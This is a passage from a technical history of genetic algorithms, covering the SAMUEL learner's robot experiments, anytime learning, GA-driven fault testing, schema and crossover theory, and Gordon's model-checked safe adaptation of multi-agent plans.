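Drifting mines made little difference to the learned plan. A vehicle that plans its whole route in advance would have to keep replanning as the mines moved, but SAMUEL's rules respond to what the sonar detects at each step. Doubling the number of mines to 50 did much more harm, which Schultz and Grefenstette attributed partly to the coarse and noisy sonar. The plan may also have become too specialised for sparse fields. Training a plan on 50 mines would have tested this. The hand-written rules, which had not adapted to any field, also did much worse with 50 mines, so at least part of the drop came from the task being harder.

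The same paper reports that the success rate rose from 40% to 83% in dogfights against an opponent with fixed rules, and from 22% to 72% in following a moving target without being caught. In all of these tasks, the target environment was still a simulator.

### Moving to real robots

The group's physical robots were two Nomad 200s, wheeled machines with a rotating turret. Each had a ring of 16 sonars to detect obstacles up to about 20 feet away, 16 infrared sensors for those within two feet, touch sensors on the base, and a laser range finder. The manufacturer supplied a simulator that could replace the robot without any change to the control program, so SAMUEL could learn rules in the simulator and the researchers could then run the same rules on the robot over a radio link.

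This simulator had unintended inaccuracies. Schultz and Grefenstette explain in *Learning Action Models as Reactive Behaviors* (1993) that it modeled communication and processing delays poorly, and that it missed some kinds of noise and the full irregularity of the real sensors. Rather than spend more time improving it, they preferred a rougher simulator and a learner that could cope with its faults. Building a very accurate simulator means working out in detail how the robot interacts with its surroundings, which is much of the knowledge that learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

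Their task was for one robot to follow a moving object around a room with obstacles, staying within a set distance without getting too close or hitting anything. They thought this was too much to learn at once and split it into two layers:

| | Navigation | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | first | second, with the navigation rules in place |
| Main inputs | sonar, infrared, the robot's position and a goal point | range finder and the robot's position |
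| Outputs | driving speed and turning rate | a new goal point and the turret's rotation |
| Decisions | two to four a second | one every few seconds |

While SAMUEL learned navigation, the goal point stayed fixed within each episode, and the starting position and obstacles varied between episodes. The researchers then froze the navigation rules. The tracking rules chose where the robot should go next, and the navigation rules took it there. This made tracking a much smaller task, because its rules did not have to handle sonar readings or wheel speeds.

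A frozen layer can also limit the performance of the layer above it. For example, rules that are good for reaching a fixed point may be too cautious for keeping up with a moving object. Schultz and Grefenstette acknowledged that the lower layer might not be the best one for the complete task and planned to study how to retrain the layers together.

In the group's work with these robots, success at navigation rose from 70% to 93.5% in 50 generations. In a later task, published in 1996, one robot had to herd another into a particular area, and success rose from 27% to 86% in 250 generations. Both results were measured in the simulator. At SAMUEL's usual settings, 250 generations would take 500,000 episodes, too many to run on a physical robot. The group put learned rules on the physical robots, but the 1993 paper gives no success rates for them, so it shows that the transfer was possible but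 not how much performance was lost.

Some years later, Potter, Meeden and Schultz repeated the 1996 herding task in simulation, using neural networks instead of rules (*Heterogeneity in the Coevolved Behaviors of Mobile Robots*). When the "sheep" only avoided obstacles, a nearly optimal controller evolved in as few as two generations, and the best one succeeded in all 500 test trials. The simulated robot got behind the sheep and moved forward with small swings to left and right, much as the 1996 robot had done. Learning was probably fast in large part because the network received positions measured relative to the sheep and the entrance to the pen, which made "get behind the sheep" easy to express, and because the designers had built in collision avoidance.

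One shepherd never managed to pen a sheep that actively tried to escape, but two shepherds succeeded in over 99% of trials. They did equally well whether they shared one controller or evolved separate ones. When Potter and colleagues added a "fox" that tried to reach the sheep, three shepherds sharing one controller succeeded in 76% of trials. The rate was 87% when the shepherd nearest the fox had a separate controller, because that shepherd learned to block the fox while the other two concentrated on herding. The researchers concluded that specialists become useful when a task needs several different skills, not merely when it is difficult.

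### Learning while the robot is working

In the 1990 experiments, the group assumed that learning would never stop. They used the current best plan in the target environment while SAMUEL kept searching for a better one in the background. They developed this into a method, which they called anytime learning because the robot has a usable plan at any time and gets a better one when the learner finds it.

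The new part was a connection from the robot back to the simulator. Suppose a robot is following a target, and the simulator is set for a target that moves at up to 10 units a second. A monitor measures the target's actual speed. If the target starts to move at 20, the monitor changes the simulator's setting, and the genetic algorithm begins learning for the new conditions. The robot keeps using its old plan until the learner has one that does better in the updated simulator. This addresses the mismatch problem by correcting the simulator while the robot is in use, but only for features that the designer has set the monitor to measure.

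The learner also stores its plans with the conditions for which it learned them. When the target speeds up, the learner searches its records for the most similar conditions and puts the plans for those conditions into the new population. If it had previously learned plans for a target moving at a similar speed, it would begin with plans that are nearly right.

A genetic algorithm has trouble adapting when conditions change because, after long learning, its population consists mostly of near-copies of its best members. Crossover between near-copies produces little that is new, and mutation at its usual low rate adds variation slowly.

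The group studied two remedies. One was to replace part of the population with random newcomers, or "random immigrants", in every generation. With 10 immigrants in a population of 100, crossover always has some fresh material, but a tenth of the trials go to mostly bad candidates, even when nothing has changed. The other was to raise the mutation rate sharply when the performance of the best candidates fell, and to lower it again once they recovered. This wastes no trials in stable periods, but the rate rises only when performance falls. If a much better solution becomes possible while the old one works as well as before, the mutation rate stays low and the population may never find it.

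### Evolving the tests

Engineers can also use a simulator and a genetic algorithm to look for a controller's weaknesses. An autonomous vehicle's control software must handle many combinations of faults, and engineers traditionally tested it by thinking up difficult cases and running them. Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong automated the search for those cases in *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms* (1993), having first presented the work the year before.

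In this arrangement, the genetic algorithm evolves the tests while the controller stays the same. Each member of the population is a fault scenario, which specifies what goes wrong with the vehicle during a simulated run, such as a sensor giving false readings or a control no longer responding. The simulator runs the controller through each scenario. The genetic algorithm then breeds new scenarios from those that made the controller do something noteworthy, so later tests concentrate on similar combinations of faults.

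Whether a scenario is noteworthy depends on the number of faults as well as the result. An engineer learns little from a crash after five simultaneous faults, but much more from a crash after one small fault or a safe run with five. Schultz and colleagues therefore ran two searches. To find where the controller was fragile, the first looked for the smallest set of faults that would degrade the vehicle's performance, so its score had to favour scenarios with few faults and bad results. The second measured the controller's redundancy by looking for the largest set of faults it could tolerate without much loss, so its score had to favour many faults and good results.

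The method gives no guarantees. If the first search finds a single fault that causes a crash, the engineer has a real weakness in the simulated vehicle to investigate, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a weakness in an area the population didn't cover.

A group at the Navy's Patuxent River aircraft test centre soon ran into that difficulty. Davies, McMaster and Stark, in *The Use of Genetic Algorithms for Flight Test and Evaluation* (1994), wanted hard test cases for systems such as the Pilot's Associate, a set of expert systems meant to advise a fighter pilot in combat. They described their approach as running a genetic algorithm "in reverse". (They also wrote that nobody had used genetic algorithms for testing before, although their references include the 1992 paper by Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong.) In their trial problem, the algorithm evolved the flight path of a hostile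 interceptor against a friendly fighter.

Early versions produced paths that went below the ground. After the researchers improved the scoring, the population still settled on mediocre solutions and did not find the small region around the target from which an attack would be deadly. Davies and colleagues explained that the algorithm had spent its time learning that the interceptor must approach its target, rather than the more interesting matter of how to approach it. They recommended excluding impossible cases from the encoding itself, instead of generating them and giving them bad scores, and holding constant the parts of a test that would not vary in practice. They also wanted to save copies of the population during the run, because a small weakness that the search passes on its way to a larger one may matter just as much to a tester.

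Researchers now use the same idea to test self-driving cars. A 2022 program called MOSAT looks for safety violations with a genetic algorithm that pursues several objectives at once. *CORTEX-AVD* (2025) is a framework for exploring corner cases, the awkward situations that ordinary test driving seldom produces. It cites MOSAT and Grefenstette's 1986 paper on choosing a genetic algorithm's settings. The Navy group's scenarios put faults into the vehicle, whereas a traffic scenario can leave the car working properly and vary what other road users do. The number of faults gave Schultz and colleagues a simple measure of how demanding a test was, but traffic has no equally simple count. A search that rewards only collisions can fill up with crashes that no driver could have avoided.

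## What could be proved about genetic operators

SAMUEL's experiments showed that one design of crossover, at one mutation rate, helped on the missile task, but they gave no rule for choosing operators on a new problem. Spears and De Jong looked for general rules by calculating what crossover and mutation do to schemata, the patterns that many strings in a population share. Gordon later proved that certain changes to a plan can never break a safety rule.

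### Schemata

A schema fixes the values at some positions of a string and leaves the others free. For example, the schema 11\*\*\*\* covers every six-bit string that begins with two ones. Its order is the number of fixed positions, here 2, and its defining length is the distance between the first and last fixed positions, here 1. The schema 1\*\*\*\*0 also has order 2, but its defining length is 5.

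Holland's schema theorem sets a minimum for the number of strings that will fit a schema in the next generation, on average. In the notation below, which uses the quantities that Riddle (1999) lists in her lecture notes, *m* strings of length *L* fit the schema now, *f* is their average fitness and *F* is the average fitness of the whole population. The schema has order *k* and defining length *d*, and *c* and *u* are the probabilities of crossover (with one cut) and of mutation at each bit:

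expected number ≥ *m* × (*f* / *F*) × (1 − *c* × *d* / (*L* − 1)) × (1 − *u*)^*k*

In the earlier six-bit example, the starting population was 110110, 001001, 100000 and 000100. Only 110110 fits 11\*\*\*\*, and selection alone should give it two copies. One of the five possible cuts separates the two fixed bits, so the expected number falls to 1.6 if every pair undergoes crossover. Mutating one bit in a thousand hardly changes that number.

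For 1\*\*\*\*0, every cut falls between the fixed bits, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. Yet when 110110 and 100000 exchange tails after the third bit, the children are 110000 and 100110, and both still fit the schema. Both parents start with 1 and end with 0, so the exchange leaves those bits unchanged. The theorem can therefore greatly underestimate how often a schema survives crossover.

### How crossover breaks up schemata

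Most genetic algorithms at the time used crossover with one or two cuts. Several experimenters had reported good results with more cuts, and with uniform crossover, which decides separately for each position whether the parents exchange their bits. Uniform crossover makes about *L*/2 cuts on average for a string of length *L*, which should have been very harmful according to the traditional theory. De Jong's thesis had analysed crossover with *n* cuts for schemata of order 2. In *An Analysis of Multi-Point Crossover* (1990), De Jong and Spears extended this to schemata of any order and to uniform crossover.

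For an order-2 schema, the outcome depends on whether the number of cuts between the two fixed positions is odd or even. At each cut, crossover switches from copying one parent to copying the other. With an even number of cuts, both values come from the same parent and the schema survives, while an odd number separates them.

Consider a string of 11 bits, which has ten gaps where a cut can fall, and draw each cut independently. If the fixed positions are next to each other, one gap lies between them, and a single cut misses it with probability 0.9. With two cuts, both miss it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both land in it, so that the second undoes the first, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is 0.82. If the positions are 9 apart, the two terms swap places and the total is again 0.82. In general, if a fraction *p* of the gaps lies between the positions, the schema survives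 with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2*p*)^*n*:

| Crossover | Positions 1 apart | 5 apart | 9 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Two cuts | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Three cuts | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Four cuts | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One-point crossover strongly favours schemata whose fixed positions are close together. This bias is useful only if the designer put related bits next to each other, and on a new problem the designer may not know which bits are related. Uniform crossover has no such bias, but it is more likely to disrupt schemata of higher order. The *k* fixed values of an order-*k* schema all come from the same parent with probability 2 × (½)^*k*, which is 0.25 for order 3 and 0.125 for order 4.

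These figures assume that the second parent has none of the schema's values. If it has one of the two values in an order-2 schema, one of the two children always fits the schema, wherever the cuts fall. If the second parent has each value with probability one half, it lacks both only a quarter of the time, so the survival rate of 0.82 rises to 0.955 and the rate of 0.10 rises to 0.775. De Jong and Spears took shared values into account in the 1990 paper, which gave them tighter bounds. As a population converges and its members share more of their bits, crossover of any kind disrupts less.

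By then, the search may need disruption. If two parents differ only at two neighbouring positions, crossover produces a new string only when it separates those positions. With 11-bit strings, one-point crossover does this 10% of the time, two-point crossover 18% and uniform crossover 50%. Otherwise, the children are copies of the parents, and the algorithm uses its trials on strings it has already scored.

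Population size helps to explain why experiments did not simply favour the least disruptive operator. In *An analysis of the interacting roles of population size and crossover*, De Jong and Spears (1991) found that disruption alone was not a sufficient guide to choosing a form of crossover, and that considering population size as well gave a clearer picture. A small population tends to converge and lose its variety sooner than a large one, so it has more to gain from a disruptive operator. Their fuller treatment the following year, *A formal analysis of the role of multi-point crossover in genetic algorithms*, added two measures, one of an operator's potential to recombine schemata and one of its power to explore.

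Parameterised uniform crossover lets the user set the amount of disruption by replacing the fair coin at each position with a biased one. If the parents exchange each bit with probability 0.1, an order-2 schema survives with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This matches two cuts at the best distances, but it holds at every distance. For order 4 the probability is 0.66, compared with 0.125 for the fair coin. The best setting also depends on selection. If the algorithm always keeps its best strings, a bad child wastes one trial but destroys nothing, so the algorithm can tolerate more disruption. *Raising GA Performance by Simultaneous Tuning of Selective Pressure and Recombination Disruptiveness*, by Van Kemenade, Kok and Eiben, proposed adjusting selection and disruption together.

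### Crossover or mutation

Users of genetic algorithms generally treated crossover as the main operator and mutation as a safeguard against losing bit values. Other schools disagreed. According to Spears and colleagues, evolutionary programming, a method from the 1960s, worked without crossover, and John Koza evolved computer programs without mutation. In *Crossover or Mutation?* (1993), Spears pointed out that no one had shown theoretically that either operator was less powerful than the other.

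Spears compared the operators on two effects, which his *Schema Theory* (2000) defines in the same terms for both. Disruption is the chance that a schema fails to survive. Construction is the chance that an operator creates a schema when each parent fits a simpler part of it. To make the comparison fair, Spears treated mutation as also taking two parents and producing two children.

A case with two bits illustrates the difference. Suppose one parent has 10 at two positions, the other has 01, and 11 would be better. Uniform crossover produces 11 in one of the children half the time. Mutation has to flip the zero in one of the parents and leave the one alone. Now suppose that both parents already have 11. Crossover can't break the pair, because exchanging equal bits changes nothing, but mutation can:

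| Operator | Builds 11 from 10 and 01 | A child keeps 11 when both parents have it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform crossover | 50% | 100% |
| Mutation, rate 0.001 | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Mutation, rate 0.1 | 17% | 81% |
| Mutation, rate 0.5 | 44% | 25% |

Raising the mutation rate brings mutation's level of construction closer to crossover's, but only by destroying what the parents have in common. However, mutation can produce a value that neither parent has, which crossover cannot do. Spears concluded that each operator has important characteristics that the other lacks.

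The analysis did not settle which operator a given problem needs. Preserving the bits that parents share helps if those bits are good and hurts if they are bad, and the schema calculations contain no information about which is the case. Spears and colleagues concluded that, because the right mixture of operators is hard to know in advance, the algorithm should probably adapt its operators as it runs. Spears had already shown that a genetic algorithm could choose between two forms of crossover in this way, but there was little other work on adaptive crossover.

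### What schema arguments leave out

The schema theorem is correct, but critics objected to what people inferred from it. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) quotes Mühlenbein's judgement that the theorem is "almost a tautology, only describing proportional selection". The theorem does not explain why crossover should build better strings. Radcliffe made the more damaging objection that the theorem still holds if the encoding assigns bit strings to solutions at random. Under such an encoding, a string's neighbours and offspring are no more likely to be good than any other string, so no genetic algorithm could be expected to beat random search. Since the theorem holds even in this case, it can't explain why genetic algorithms work with other encodings.

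Grefenstette also criticised schema arguments in *Deception Considered Harmful* (1992). Some theorists called a problem deceptive if comparing schemata by their average fitness over all possible strings led away from the best string, and they expected genetic algorithms to find such problems hard. Grefenstette objected that a genetic algorithm works only with the strings in its current population, not with those averages, and that selection has already made the population an unrepresentative sample.

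The six-bit example shows how large the difference can be. Over all 64 strings, those with a one in the third place have an average fitness of 3.5, and those with a zero there average 2.5. After one generation the population was 110111, 001000, 110000 and 100110. Only 001000 has a one in the third place, and its fitness is 1, while the other three average 3.3. Selection therefore favours the zero, although a one in that place always adds a point.

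The zero spreads because it sits in strings that are good for other reasons, an effect known as hitchhiking. Hitchhiking was a serious problem on functions that researchers had designed to suit genetic algorithms. These functions gave points for complete blocks of ones, which crossover could then combine. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* recounts that the researchers expected the genetic algorithm to beat simple hill climbing on these functions, but it did not. The hill climber that beat it started from a random string, flipped one random bit at a time and kept the result unless the score fell.

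Spears and colleagues noted that schema theory dealt mainly with the payoff a search accumulates as it runs, which is close to De Jong's on-line performance. This was part of the trouble, because many users wanted the single best string, and the theory offered little guidance on how long it would take to find.

### Proofs about running time

Later theorists calculated running time directly, as the average number of strings an algorithm has to score before it finds the best one. Jansen and Wegener (1998), in *On the Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, gave an early proof that crossover can help. Such proofs now usually use the Jump function, on which fitness rises with the number of ones in the string until only a few are missing, then drops sharply, except at the string of all ones, which has the highest score.

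With 100 bits and a gap of three, a population easily reaches strings with 97 ones and then gets stuck, because strings with 98 or 99 ones score badly. Mutation at a rate of 1% per bit must then flip the three remaining zeros and no other bits, which happens about once in 2.7 million attempts. If two parents with 97 ones have no zeros in the same position, they differ at six positions, and uniform crossover produces a child with ones at all six with probability (½)^6, or one in 64.

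Crossover's advantage on Jump depends on having parents with zeros in different places. Mutation creates these differences over time, but frequent crossover can remove them faster, which makes the search much slower. If crossover is rare enough, even a very small population keeps enough variety. De Jong and Spears had found a connection between crossover and population variety by experiment, and the proofs on Jump made it precise for one function.

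Crossover also helps on a much easier function, the count of ones in a string. For a broad range of genetic algorithms with moderate population sizes, theorists have proved that adding crossover makes the search at least twice as fast as the best algorithm that uses only standard mutation, apart from small terms. A mutation that gains a one in one place and loses a one in another leaves the fitness unchanged, but it can produce two equally fit strings with ones in different places, which crossover can then combine. Because crossover makes such mutations useful, the best mutation rate rises from 1 to about 1.6 flips per string.

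Theoretical work from 2025 compares the operators near the best solution. If a string already has 95 ones out of 100, flipping a random bit does harm 95% of the time. Crossover only redistributes the parents' bits, so any ones that one child loses go to the other. The analysis finds that helpful and harmful crossovers are therefore equally likely, which suggests that crossover may complement mutation most usefully when most mutations are harmful. Crossover can still produce only the combinations that the current population allows. All of these results concern bit strings and very simple measures of fitness, and none extends to rule sets like SAMUEL's, which are scored in noisy simulations.

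### Keeping an adapting plan within its rules

Gordon wanted to guarantee that an agent would not do certain things while it was still learning, whereas a running-time proof is about how soon a search will succeed. In 1998 she introduced the idea of learning operators that preserve safety properties, and *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) developed it into a method. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had called in 1994 for practical ways to make software obey this law. It is too general to check, so Gordon worked with specific rules, such as never deleting a user's file.

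Speed mattered because an agent might have to adapt in an emergency. Gordon's example was a 1991 failure in New York, when AT&T put its own generators on the local power grid to help with a shortage. By her account, the change overloaded the local supply, AT&T lost power, and the breakdown spread through the national telephone network to air traffic control. People made that change by hand, but she expected software to make more such changes in future.

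SAMUEL's plans were poorly suited to the method. Gordon acknowledged that a set of rules may be more compact, but the interactions between rules make it very hard to verify. Her plans were finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states, a set of permitted actions in each state, and conditions for moving from one state to another. In her main example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet:

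| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Far rover | collecting, delivering | collect, deliver |
| Intermediate rover | receiving, delivering | receive, deliver |
| Lander | transmitting, pausing, receiving | transmit, pause, receive |

At each step every agent chooses an action, observes the relevant actions of the others and moves to its next state. Under one rule, the intermediate rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Gordon called such bans on actions Invariance properties. The other rule, a Response property, requires that if the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives.

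A program called a model checker combines the three plans into one joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possible states. To check the ban, it follows all possible transitions from every permitted starting state and looks for the forbidden combination of actions. To check the Response rule, it looks for a loop that could keep the lander from ever receiving after the far rover has delivered. Gordon's checker confirmed that the original plans obeyed both rules. But the work grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents with three states each have about 3.5 billion joint states.

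In Gordon's scheme, designers or an evolutionary algorithm produce the initial plans, and the model checker verifies them before the agents start work. The agents then adapt by one small mutation at a time, and the model checker has to verify the plan again after each one. Gordon first saved time by proving that some mutations don't require another check.

Deleting an action is one of these. If the lander's transmitter is damaged, learning can remove "transmit" from its permitted actions. Every sequence of actions that the new plan allows was already possible under the old one, and all of those obeyed the rules, so the new plan must obey them too. (The lander can still pause, so the deletion does not leave it without an action.)

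Redirecting a transition is less safe. Suppose the intermediate rover is receiving, the lander is transmitting and the far rover delivers. In the original plans, the intermediate rover then moves to its delivering state and the lander to its receiving state. If learning changes the lander's plan so that it stays in its transmitting state, the intermediate rover must deliver at the next step and the lander may transmit at the same time. This would break the ban, even though the lander has gained no new state or action.

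The outcome would differ if the agents shared and altered one joint plan. Redirection to a joint state the agents could already reach cannot break a ban, because the original check covered every action possible from that state. It could still break a Response rule by creating a loop that delays the response forever. Whether an operator is safe therefore depends on the kind of rule and on whether the agents learn separately.

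For operators without a guarantee, Gordon wrote incremental algorithms that mainly check what the change could have affected. If the old plan obeyed a rule, any violation in the new one must involve something that the mutation changed, so a full search repeats much of the earlier work. In tests, one of her algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. This was the best result she reported, and an agent could not count on that speedup for every change.

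The guarantee covers only the model, in which Gordon assumed that all agents act in step and correctly observe the actions that matter to them. If the real lander misread what the rover was doing, the two could break the ban even though their plans had passed the check. The checker also tests only the rules it is given. A lander with no "transmit" action would obey both rules in the example but never send anything to Earth.

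When a plan fails verification, the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that breaks the rule. Gordon intended the counterexample to guide the choice of a different mutation or a repair, but left plan repair to future research. An agent could reject an unsafe change and try another, but it had no guarantee of finding one that was both safe and useful before the emergency ended.
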